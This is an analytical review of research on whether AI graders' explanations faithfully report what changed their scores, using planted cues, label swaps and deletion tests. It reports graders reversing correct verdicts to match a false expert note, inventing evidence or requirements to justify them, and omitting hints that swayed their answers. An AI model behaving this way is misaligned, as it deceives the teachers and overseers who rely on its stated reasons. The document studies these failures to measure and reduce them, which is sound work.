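Suppose that a teacher has 100 answers to the ice question, all worth 3 points. A grader marks them with no extra information and wrongly gives 4 to five of them. It then marks them again with a note attached to each, "a colleague gave this 4". (The numbers here are invented.)

| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that get the correct 3 | 95 | 65 |
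| Answers that get 4 | 5 | 35 |
| Explanations of a 4 that mention the note | – | 10 |

The number of wrong 4s rose from 5 to 35, so the note caused about 30 shifts. If all 10 mentions of the note belong to answers that shifted, the grader didn't mention it for 20 shifts. If five of the mentions belong to answers that would have received a 4 anyway, that number rises to 25. The grader therefore didn't mention the note in about two-thirds to five-sixths of the shifts.

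The first column is needed to interpret the second. If the grader had given 33 answers a 4 without the note, then giving 35 answers a 4 with it would suggest that the note changed only about two scores. Most of the 25 explanations that don't mention the note could then be faithful, because the note wouldn't have affected those scores.

Marking the answers twice without the note would also show how many scores change on their own, as the repeated runs did for reversed scales. The total of about 30 is more reliable than a claim about any particular answer, because that answer's score might have gone from 3 to 4 without the note. Another control would be a note that suggests no score, such as "a colleague has read this answer", to test whether any added sentence has the same effect.

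Mentioning the note doesn't prove that it changed the score, either. The explanation for one of the 65 answers that still got 3 might mention the note and reject it: "A colleague gave this 4, but the lattice is missing."

When the explanation doesn't mention the note that raised the score, the grader has to justify the extra point some other way. It might accept "gets bigger when it freezes" as a description of the lattice. But the student wrote those words in both versions, and the grader didn't accept them without the note, so they can't explain the change on their own. The note may have led the grader to read them more generously, in which case the explanation is incomplete rather than entirely false. It would still mislead a teacher who wanted to know why the student got the point.

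### A false note from an expert

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, ran a similar test on graders that check the work of AI agents. The graders could run code, query databases and inspect files before giving a verdict. Programs had independently determined whether each task was complete, so the correct verdicts were known.

Four graders each judged every item three times without a note and three times with one. The note said that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached a confident conclusion, which was always the opposite of the grader's majority verdict without the note. The note led graders to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the grader and the dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 18% of its correct verdicts across all five datasets.

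Some of these verdicts might have changed even without the note, since three fresh runs could produce a different majority. The main comparison doesn't include such runs. But a related experiment suggests that the note's content matters. A note that named a source but made no claim about the work had about the same effect on Sonnet 4.6 as irrelevant text of the same length. Confident claims had more effect than tentative ones, and claims from an expert had more effect than claims from another language model.

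To find out how the graders went wrong, three models compared each overturned verdict with the grader's run without the note. They classified 67% of Sonnet 4.6's cases and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's as "over-trust", meaning that the grader investigated much as it had without the note, reached the correct conclusion in its own words and then reversed it to match the note. In one example, a grader confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved successfully, then failed the work because the expert had supposedly found a problem. Opus 4.7 was also one of the three classifying models and had the deciding vote when they all disagreed, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

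If an over-trusting grader writes that it is deferring to the expert, it may be explaining a bad decision faithfully. Brown and colleagues describe other cases in which the grader invented evidence or an extra requirement to justify its new verdict, and those are better examples of unfaithfulness. For their main results, they count overturned verdicts rather than explanations that mention the note. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a note can change a verdict, but it doesn't measure how often graders conceal that influence.

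### Labels that the explanations leave out

Marioriyad and colleagues had six graders choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason, using 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. Each text carried an invented label, such as a year or the author's level of education. The graders saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time, so a grader that ignored the labels would choose the same text both times. The researchers also counted how often the graders' reasons mentioned the labels.

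The table shows some of the results. The shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often a grader chose the first text when the labels were swapped.

| Label | Grader | Texts | Shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year (1950 or 2025) | GPT-4o | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Year (1950 or 2025) | Qwen3 235B | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Year (1950 or 2025) | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |
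| Author's education | Qwen3 235B | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Author's ethnicity | Qwen3 235B | Factual answers | 3 | 46% |
| Author's ethnicity | Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |

The rows with no mentions are the easiest to interpret. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories moved 71 points toward the text with the recent date, and none of its explanations mentioned the dates, so none acknowledged the shift. The 57% mention rate for Qwen3 235B is harder to interpret because it covers all the explanations, not only those for choices that changed. As in the ice example, some of the mentions may belong to choices that the label didn't affect.

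The ethnicity rows show that a model can mention a factor that has little or no influence on its choices. Qwen3 235B mentioned ethnicity in almost half of its explanations, but its choices moved by only 3 points. This is a net figure, so individual changes in opposite directions could have canceled out. A researcher who read only the explanations would conclude that ethnicity influenced Qwen3 235B more than dates influenced GPT-4o, but the choices show the reverse.

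Across all the labels and graders, the average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. The average rate of mention was 2% for stories and 10% for factual answers. Labels seem to have more influence, and to be mentioned less often, when the standard for a good answer is less definite.

The prompt probably contributed to the low rates. It asked for the choice first and then for a brief explanation of why that text was better, which may have led graders to write only about the text's merits. All six graders are older models that answer without extended reasoning, so the rates may not apply to current ones. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with the same kind of labels, found that verdicts shifted but no explanation mentioned a label in any condition.

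### Five label conditions

A label can also change a verdict for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Tapwal and colleagues tried to separate these effects with five small open-weight graders, each comparing 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs and judged 94 and 92 of them to be ties, so a grader usually had no good reason to prefer either summary.

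The graders saw the pairs under five conditions:

- In the blind condition, the summaries had no labels.
- In the "truth" condition, one label attributed the first summary to a language model and another attributed the second to a traditional program.
- In the flip condition, the team swapped those two labels.
- In the placebo condition, the summaries carried credible-looking badges with no useful information.
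- In the reveal-after condition, the grader gave a verdict with the swapped labels, then saw the original ones and could revise it.

(The name "truth" is misleading for these pairs, because a language model wrote both summaries.)

The team also compared three grading procedures. The grader gave a direct verdict with a short explanation, reasoned through criteria such as accuracy and fluency before its verdict, or wrote down its evidence before giving any scores. Each cell in the table gives the number of times Gemma 2 9B chose the first summary, chose the second and declared a tie.

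| Procedure | Blind | "Truth" labels | Placebo badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 960 / 40 / 0 |
| Reasoning through criteria | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 540 / 220 / 240 |
| Evidence before scoring | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

With direct verdicts, the "truth" labels moved Gemma's choices 46 points toward the first summary, and the placebo badges moved them 42 points in the same direction. Much of the effect may therefore come from having any badge in the prompt, rather than from a preference for language models over traditional programs. The placebo was worth including because the first two conditions alone would have suggested such a preference.

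The flip condition should have helped to settle the question, because it puts the language-model label on the second summary, which a grader that prefers language models should then favor. But the published results conflict. Gemma's direct verdicts moved 26 points toward the first summary in the raw counts, and 24 points toward the second in a separate analysis. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the graders followed the label or favored the first summary whatever its label.

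When the labels changed after the verdict, graders using either of the first two procedures revised their choice 76% to 85% of the time. The summaries hadn't changed, so the new labels must have caused most of these revisions, unless being asked again alone made the graders reconsider.

Tapwal and colleagues also compared explanations for pairs on which the labels left the verdict unchanged. On their scale, 0 means that two explanations are identical and 1 means that they are as different as possible. The averages were between 0.75 and 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. The scale comes from the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts:

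difference = (1 − cosine) / 2.

A difference of 0.75 corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be surprising for two explanations of the same pair of summaries. The figure may reflect a problem with the measurement, so it is weak evidence that labels change the explanations.

### Fixing the evidence before the score

The third procedure, which Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference, is designed to make the explanation faithful by construction. The grader first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support them. It is not allowed to edit the notes afterward. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes, and the totals determine the verdict.

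With the evidence fixed first, the "truth" labels increased the share of choices for the first summary by at most about 1 percentage point for any of the five graders, compared with 29 to 49 points for direct verdicts. Reasoning through criteria without fixing the evidence did not keep verdicts similarly stable. When the team padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts moved toward it by 9 to 14 points with criteria alone, 4 to 11 points for direct verdicts and at most 2 points with fixed evidence.

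However, the graders that fixed their evidence returned a tie for 82% to 94% of the pairs even without labels. Ties were usually the right verdict here, but labels would also have no effect on a grader that declared every pair a tie. A better test would attach the favorable label to the clearly worse summary in a pair. Tapwal and colleagues did compare summaries of unequal quality, and the graders nearly always preferred the better ones, but the paper doesn't state which procedure these graders used.

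Labels can still influence the score when the evidence is fixed. In the published prompt, the labels appear beside the summaries while the grader writes its notes. A grader might write more positive notes about a summary with a favorable label, then base the score only on those notes. Its explanation would quote the notes without mentioning the label that influenced them.

One remedy is to give the first step only the source and the summaries, and the second step only the notes. The score then can't depend directly on a label, because the model that assigns it receives no labels. *AutoSCORE* partly does this for rubrics by using two calls, but its second call still includes the student's whole answer, so the score can depend on something missing from the evidence record.

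Asking for evidence without separating the steps seems to do much less. Brown and colleagues tested a checklist that required the grader to work out the task's requirements and cite an observation for each one before passing the work. With the checklist, the false note overturned 16% of correct verdicts, down from 18% without it. A single sentence warning the grader not to defer to earlier reviews reduced the share to 5%. But the warning also made the grader less likely to accept the expert's note when it was right. The share of verdicts wrong without the note that it corrected fell from 30% to 12%.

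### Deleting the sentences an explanation names

Whereas cue tests add something that should not matter, deletion tests remove something that the explanation identifies as important and check whether the score changes. In the ice example, the explanation might attribute 2 points to the words "Ice is less dense than liquid water". If deleting those words doesn't change the score, they probably weren't the reason for the points.

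*From Scoring to Explanations* applied this test to models that rate the quality of teachers' feedback in classroom transcripts on a scale from 1 to 7. Nine language models scored 1,230 transcript segments. In response to a separate prompt, each model listed the ten sentences that mattered most. The study then removed those sentences one at a time and had the same model rescore the transcript after each deletion.

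For comparison, it trained eight smaller models on human ratings and used SHAP to choose their ten sentences. SHAP, a standard method, estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output by comparing outputs with and without that part across many combinations of the other parts.

The study reports the average change in score per deletion. Write f_0 for the score of the full transcript and f_10 for the score after ten deletions. Each change is the score before a deletion minus the score after it, so all the scores in between cancel and

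average change = (f_0 − f_10) / 10.

Multiplying the published averages by 10 therefore gives the total drop in score, shown in the next table. The table also includes a control, the drop after removing random sentences of similar length.

| Scoring model | How the ten sentences were chosen | Drop after removing them | Drop after removing random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 |
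| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | Its own list | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own list | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | Its own list | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Qwen3 235B's list clearly contains sentences that affect the score it gives, but Mistral Small's list does little better than a random selection. The totals can understate how well a list identifies such sentences, because some raise a score and others lower it, and these effects can cancel out. A list that correctly identified a teacher's best and worst moments could produce a total drop close to zero.

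These results only weakly support the conclusion in *From Scoring to Explanations* that SHAP is more faithful than the language models' own lists. Averaged over all the models, the total drop was about 0.18 points for SHAP and 0.17 for the language models' lists. The study also removed the sentences identified as important for one kind of model and had the other kind score the result. The trained models' scores changed much less when a language model's chosen sentences were removed than when SHAP's were. But a language model's list is supposed to explain that model's own score, so failing to explain another model's score doesn't make it unfaithful. More interestingly, removing the single most important sentence according to SHAP often caused a large, immediate change in the language models' scores, although SHAP had analyzed different models.

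On average, the two kinds of list had only one or two sentences in common out of ten. The language models wrote their lists in response to a separate request, so the results may not apply to an explanation that a grader gives along with its score. The scores were poor. The best language model was off by 1.02 points on average, while giving every transcript the median rating would have been off by 0.96. A deletion test can still work on such a model because it measures what the score depends on, not whether the score is right.

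### Why deletion is hard to interpret

*From Scoring to Explanations* acknowledges that deleting sentences also makes a text unnatural. If a teacher's question disappears from a transcript, the student's reply may no longer make sense, and the rating could fall because the conversation is confusing. Removing random sentences as a comparison only partly controls for this. The sentences that matter most to a rating may also be the ones needed to follow the conversation, so removing them could cause more confusion than removing random ones.

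The same problem can affect a short answer. If a researcher deletes "Ice is less dense than liquid water" from the example answer, the remaining sentence begins "because water gets bigger when it freezes". Under the rubric, the answer should lose 2 points for density, but a grader might also react to the broken sentence. Changing the words to "Ice is denser than liquid water" keeps the answer readable, but the student then makes a false claim instead of omitting a true one. Matton and colleagues use both kinds of edit, replacing information in some versions of a question and removing it in others.

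Repetition can completely hide a claim's influence on the score. If a student states twice that ice is less dense than water, deleting either statement should leave the score at 3, even though that claim earned 2 of the 3 points. A researcher would have to delete both statements to see the effect.

Even if deleting a sentence changes the score, the explanation could be wrong about why the sentence mattered. A grader might cite a teacher's question as an example of good probing when the rating rose because the question was long. Lengthening the question without making it more probing would help show which feature affected the score.

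### Removing parts of a human explanation

People's explanations may be unfaithful too. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, examined 400 records in which ten human tutors graded narrative essays. The tutors marked ten criteria, worth 40 points in total, and linked passages to the criteria they supported. Talsania and colleagues built a formula that reconstructs a score from these explanations, then removed parts of the explanations to see how the reconstructed score changed.

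Removing one of the three most influential criteria lowered the score by about 25% on average, while removing one of the three least influential lowered it by less than 1%. Removing quoted passages had little effect. Talsania and colleagues suggest that the rubric is central to interpreting a score, and that tutors may choose quotations mainly to justify a judgment they have already made.

The formula guarantees much of this result. For each criterion, it calculates

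support = average over the quoted passages of (mark / maximum mark).

Every passage linked to the same criterion has the same mark, so the average doesn't depend on how many passages there are. If a tutor gives 2 out of 3 for characters and quotes four passages, the support is 2/3, and it stays 2/3 until all four are removed, when it drops to 0. Removing the criterion takes away its whole contribution at once. The formula would therefore produce this difference between removing passages and removing the criterion even if a particular quotation had decided the tutor's mark.

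The comparison between influential and uninfluential criteria is also partly circular, because Talsania and colleagues sorted the criteria by how much removing them changed the reconstructed score, then tested the sorting by removing them again from the same records.

The tutors did not regrade anything, and Talsania and colleagues state that their results don't identify what caused the original marks. The experiment can show which parts of a written explanation the reconstructed score depends on, but not which parts of the essay the tutor responded to. To find that out, tutors would have to mark altered essays, and a tutor who remembered the original might mark the new version differently for that reason alone. An LLM grader can mark both versions in separate runs, with no memory of the first.

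## The argument for testing faithfulness on known-answer scoring tasks

The argument for using answers with known correct scores in a cue test of a grader's explanations has four premises: the correct score exists before the grader runs, an irrelevant cue should not change it, the rubric lists the reasons an explanation may give, and the results carry over to other tasks. All four face serious objections, and the last is the weakest.

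### The correct score exists before the grader runs

The correct score for the ice answer is set at 3 points before any model reads it, so nobody has to decide afterward whether a 4 was reasonable. But answer keys contain errors and omit valid answers, and a rubric can include requirements that aren't in the task. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) measured how much harm such requirements can do. An AI agent inspected a synthetic cloud computing account for security problems and wrote a report, which a grader checked against the known contents of the account. Handwritten checks passed 96% to 98% of correct reports. Model-written checks for the same accounts passed only 2% to 8%, and results were similar across three grading models.

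A report had to pass every check, so each unnecessary check could make more correct reports fail. If ten checks each passed three-quarters of correct reports, independently of one another, only about 6% (0.75^10) would pass all ten. Asking a model to review a handwritten rubric had a similar effect. The model added requirements such as advice on fixing the problems, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%.

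The best reply is that a cue test compares two runs with the same answer, rubric and key, so a mistake in the key can't by itself create a difference between the scores. It can only mislead the researcher about whether a change in score was an improvement. The researcher also needs only a few hundred secure items, not a whole exam, and can use answers written to earn a particular score. But few cues would lead a grader to give points to a blank page, so the test needs partly right answers, whose correct scores are harder to establish.

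### An irrelevant cue should not move the score

If adding a colleague's mark to the prompt changes the score by more than the ordinary variation between runs, the mark caused the change. That variation depends on the grader's settings. When GPT-5.6 Luna graded the same answers repeatedly in Lin's experiment, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.080 of full marks at low reasoning effort and 0.038 at high effort. If a test graded 100 answers once with the colleague's mark and once without it, the margin of error on the average change in score would be about 0.022 of full marks at low effort and 0.011 at high effort.

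But a colleague's mark may be legitimate evidence. Imagine that a grader puts the chance that the ice answer deserves 4 at 30% and the chance that it deserves 3 at 70%, and that colleagues choose the right one of these two scores 80% of the time. After reading that a colleague gave 4, the grader should raise the 30% to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%,

so changing its score to 4 would be sensible. Some of the labels that Marioriyad and colleagues describe as irrelevant are open to the same objection. One label attributed a factual answer to an expert, and experts are more likely than strangers to be right.

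Part of the reply is that a rubric's criteria concern what the student wrote, so a colleague's opinion earns no points, however well informed it is. The prompt can state this. The opinion should also carry little weight when the grader has good grounds for its own mark. If the grader had initially put the chance that the answer deserved a 4 at 2%, the same note would raise it to only about 8%.

Whether or not relying on the colleague was sensible, a faithful explanation would report it.

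### The rubric lists the reasons an explanation may give

Almost anything could count as a reason for preferring one story to another, but a model's explanation of the ice score can legitimately cite only density, the lattice and floating. A researcher can compare the mark and comment on each criterion with and without the cue. If the extra point always appears under the lattice criterion, the researcher knows to examine the comment on that criterion.

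However, a grader can settle on a score first and cite the right criteria afterward. Huang and colleagues point out that a plausible rationale for an essay score doesn't guarantee that the model used the rubric. Criteria might even hide a cue's influence. Tapwal and colleagues rewrote one summary in each pair in a more confident tone without changing its facts. Graders' choices moved toward the confident version by 8 to 14 percentage points when they reasoned through criteria, compared with 4 to 11 points when they gave direct verdicts. The researchers suspect that the graders rewarded assertiveness under criteria such as fluency.

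Comparing the two runs can show that a stated reason doesn't explain the extra point, as with "gets bigger when it freezes". The researcher still has to decide whether the explanation acknowledges the cue, and methods for deciding this give different results.

### Three ways to detect an acknowledgment

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open-weight reasoning models had changed its answer to match a hint. The questions were multiple-choice, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Young used three methods to decide whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint:

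- A word search looked for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases.
- A combined method ran the same search, then had three language models vote on the cases without a match. It found an acknowledgment in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

The gap between the combined method and Claude depended heavily on the type of hint.

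| Type of hint | Combined method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (a person's suggested answer) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model's supposed earlier answer) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

(The table omits the word search because its published rates by type of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%, which conflicts with the 74.4%.)

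When the hint was a person's suggestion, there were 883 cases in which the combined method found an acknowledgment and Claude didn't, and 2 in which the reverse happened. In a typical disagreement, the model notes that a professor suggested B, then writes that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The combined method counts this as an acknowledgment because the reasoning mentions the professor. Claude doesn't, because the model attributes its answer to the analysis.

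Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems better for measuring faithfulness. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false, even though it mentioned the professor. Claude isn't always the stricter method, though. In a metadata case, it accepted a vague reference to the "expected format" as an acknowledgment.

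The choice of method also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the combined method and seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. No people labeled the cases, so the comparison can't show which method is most accurate.

Even a fairly accurate detector can distort a low acknowledgment rate. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a language model to detect acknowledgments and found that it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. If a detector misclassifies 20% of explanations that acknowledge a cue and 20% of those that don't, a true acknowledgment rate of 10% appears as 26% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2).

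The choice of text to check can matter more than the choice of detector. *Lie to Me*, the companion study that supplied Young's cases, found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their visible answers.

### When an explanation leaves out the cue

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't record everything that influenced an answer. To test this, they generated many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a set mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B with sets of 16 explanations, but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. For hints in metadata or visual markers, larger sets made little difference.

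One mention in 16 explanations is an easy standard to meet. If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87^16, or 89%. A student receives only one comment, which would usually leave out the hint. It may be fairer to call such a comment incomplete, but the student still wouldn't learn why the score changed.

### Graders that assess reasoning

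A language model used to read explanations is another grader that can make mistakes. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested three of these graders on 450 mathematics solutions in which people had originally approved every step. A model replaced one step near the middle of each solution with a plausible version that doesn't follow from the earlier steps, so Mittal and Arike knew where each error was. They use "faithfulness" to mean that the steps follow logically and no essential step is missing, so their results don't show whether a text reports what caused an output.

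The graders did two tasks. In one, they received a single step and everything before it, and decided whether the step followed. In the other, they received the whole solution and had to find the bad step, if there was one.

| Grader | Single step: errors caught | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: reported an error | Whole solution: false alarms | Whole solution: found the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
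| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

(False alarms are errors that the grader reported in the original steps or solutions.)

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors in single steps, partly because it also rejected many good steps. The graders also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the original whole solutions, so a high detection rate on the altered ones is weaker evidence than it seems.

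The graders were also too generous about missing steps. Mittal and Arike removed between 10% and 70% of the steps from the middle section of each solution and asked the graders for a completeness score from 0 to 4. With 70% removed, the graders' average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference average of 2.2. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which had the original solution and a list of the removed steps, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

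This matters because an explanation that conceals a cue leaves something out. Detection is easier in a cue test, since the detector can look for one particular note instead of any possible gap. But the text may be harder to judge, because comments on a student's answer are mostly prose, and the steps that o4-mini judged correctly contained more mathematical symbols than the ones it got wrong.

### Whether the results carry over to other tasks

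A finding about graders may not apply to models doing other work, because many scoring tasks need little written reasoning. In Lin's experiment, raising the graders' reasoning effort barely changed their average scores. If a model could assign the same score without writing anything, its explanation may be only a comment on the score. Omissions in that comment would reveal little about reasoning that a model needs to solve a problem.

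Another difficulty is that cues may have less influence on tasks that need reasoning, because a model that has worked out an answer can compare it with the suggestion. If a cue changes only 1% of scores, a researcher needs about 10,000 answers to collect 100 changes. Cue tests may therefore work best on tasks that least resemble the ones researchers most want to understand.

One reply is that the researcher needs to know the correct score, but the grader doesn't need the answer key. In Lin's experiment, reasoning effort mattered again when the graders had neither the key nor the criteria. A grader given the criteria but no key could still follow the rubric, and might have to work through the problem itself.

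The researcher can then check whether the written reasoning affects the score. Zaman and Srivastava took cases in which the model had followed a hint without mentioning it, and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so some of the reasoning affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, object that deleting or altering reasoning also changes the information it contains. They shuffle the steps instead and calculate

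dependence = L(original order) − average L(shuffled orders),

where L is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of its original answer. A large difference suggests that the order of the reasoning matters. Yu and colleagues used this measure as a reward when training Gemma 3 4B. The trained model acknowledged 34.0% of the hints that changed its answers, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative.

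Shuffling is less suitable for rubric-based grading. The marks for density, the lattice and floating can appear in any order and still add up to 3, so the measure could be near zero even if every mark was essential. Replacing one criterion's reasoning at a time would be a better check.

These replies make the test more informative, but they don't establish that its results apply to planning, programming or medical advice. The results apply most safely to other grading tasks.

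### Measuring a cue's influence without a correct answer

A more basic objection is that a researcher can measure a cue's influence without knowing the correct answer. Marioriyad and colleagues measured it by swapping labels. Zaman and Srivastava only needed the hint to differ from the model's own answer, whether or not either was correct. Tapwal and colleagues used pairs of nearly equivalent summaries.

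This objection is right that faithfulness tests don't require known answers, but a known answer is still useful. The table shows four results for the ice answer, whose correct score is 3.

| Score without the note | Colleague's mark in the note | Score with the note | What the correct score adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | The note caused an error |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | The note corrected an error |
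| 3 | 4 | 3 | The grader resisted a wrong suggestion |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | The grader rejected a correct suggestion |

Without the correct score, a researcher would know only that the grader followed the note in the first two cases and not in the others.

The direction of the error may affect what a model acknowledges. *Lie to Me* describes a study by Cornish and Rogers, using logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. "Helpful" probably means pointing toward the right answer, in which case finding this difference required knowing the answers.

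A cue that suggests a wrong score also makes the explanation easier to check. If a note leads the grader to correct a 4 to a 3, the grader can truthfully cite the missing lattice without mentioning the note. But if a note leads it to raise a correct 3 to a 4, the rubric doesn't justify the extra point, so the explanation must acknowledge the note, misdescribe the answer, misapply a criterion or be too vague to support the score.

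Knowing the correct score also helps to distinguish a grader that was influenced by a note from one that can't apply the criterion. A grader that can't tell expansion from a lattice might give 4 with or without the note, and its comment could faithfully report its misunderstanding. If the grader scores the answer correctly without the note, it can probably apply the criterion. Consistent scores alone wouldn't show this. Yu and colleagues take this approach by giving only wrong hints, on questions that the model answers correctly without them.

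But choosing answers this way can exaggerate a cue's effect. Suppose a grader scores each answer correctly 90% of the time, and a researcher keeps 100 answers that the grader scored correctly once. On the next run, the grader will get about 10 of them wrong even without a cue. The researcher therefore needs to compare the runs with the cue to new runs without it, not to the runs used to choose the answers.

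### Comparison with other tests

Multiple-choice questions with hints also have known answers, and software can easily score thousands of them. Their main weakness is that a model may choose the hinted option by chance. If 6% of a model's answers change at random and each question has four options, about 2% will move to the hinted one. Yu and colleagues use open-ended questions to make such matches less likely.

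A model is more likely to match a wrong hint by accident when giving rubric scores than when answering multiple-choice questions. Accidental changes in a score are often a single point, which is also the difference between the right score and the hint when a note suggests 4 for an answer worth 3. *CoT Faithfulness Annotation Guidelines*, written for people who check a model's labels, uses wrong hints that are very unlikely to match a guess. One example is a question about who won the most medals at the 1988 Olympics, with a hint that a professor thinks it was Michael Phelps, who was three years old at the time. A note suggesting 0 for the ice answer would be similarly hard to match by accident, but the grader might also be less likely to follow it.

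When a score changes, a rubric is more informative than a multiple-choice question because its separate marks show which criterion the extra point came from. A multiple-choice answer shows only the change of letter.

Another approach uses problems whose intermediate steps are known. A second version of *CoT Faithfulness Annotation Guidelines* has a model start at point A on a small map and always follow the outgoing path with the lowest number until it reaches a dead end. The correct route is A to C to B to D. The labels cover only responses with the correct final answer and mark where the reasoning shows the model taking each step. This can provide positive evidence that the reasoning includes the necessary work, whereas cue tests are mostly used to find omissions.

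The example also shows that it is hard to be sure a step was necessary. A model that wrongly goes straight from A to B will still finish at D. D is one of only two dead ends, so a model that guesses between them will be right half the time. A better map would send every wrong turn to a different dead end. Rubric totals have the same weakness as this map, because a grader can reach 3 with the wrong marks.

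Researchers can also have experts judge the reasoning directly. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) contains more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four language models, with expert labels for whether and where each one is unfaithful. It also compares eleven methods of detecting unfaithful reasoning. Expert labels cover a wider range of faults than a planted cue does. But experts who read only the text can miss an influence that left no trace in it, and comparing scores with and without a cue can reveal such an influence.

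### Requirements for a test

A test of graders' explanations that takes these objections seriously would need the following:

1. The answers should be partly right, and people should write the rubric. At least two people should mark every criterion separately, and the test should use only answers on which they agree.
2. The grader should mark each answer several times without a cue. The researcher keeps the answers on which it gets every criterion right, then runs it again without the cue for comparison.
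3. Some cues should suggest a score that is too high and others one that is too low. Otherwise, a general increase in leniency could look like obedience to the cue. A note of similar length that suggests no score provides a further control.
4. The prompt should state that only the student's answer can earn points, so that a colleague's opinion has no legitimate role.
5. The researcher should save the comment that a teacher or developer would read separately from the model's longer reasoning, and report acknowledgment rates for both.
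6. Before running the test, the researcher should decide whether mentioning the cue is enough or whether the explanation must attribute the score to it. At least two detection methods should read the explanations without access to the scores from the other runs. People should label a sample, and the detectors should also face explanations that someone wrote with or without an acknowledgment.
7. The acknowledgment rate should cover only scores that moved to the suggested value. Since some would have moved anyway, the researcher should give a range, using the runs without the cue to estimate how many.
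8. Part of the test should withhold the answer key from the grader and replace its written reasoning for one criterion at a time. If the scores stay the same, the test measures whether the grader's comments are honest, but not whether its reasoning produced the scores.
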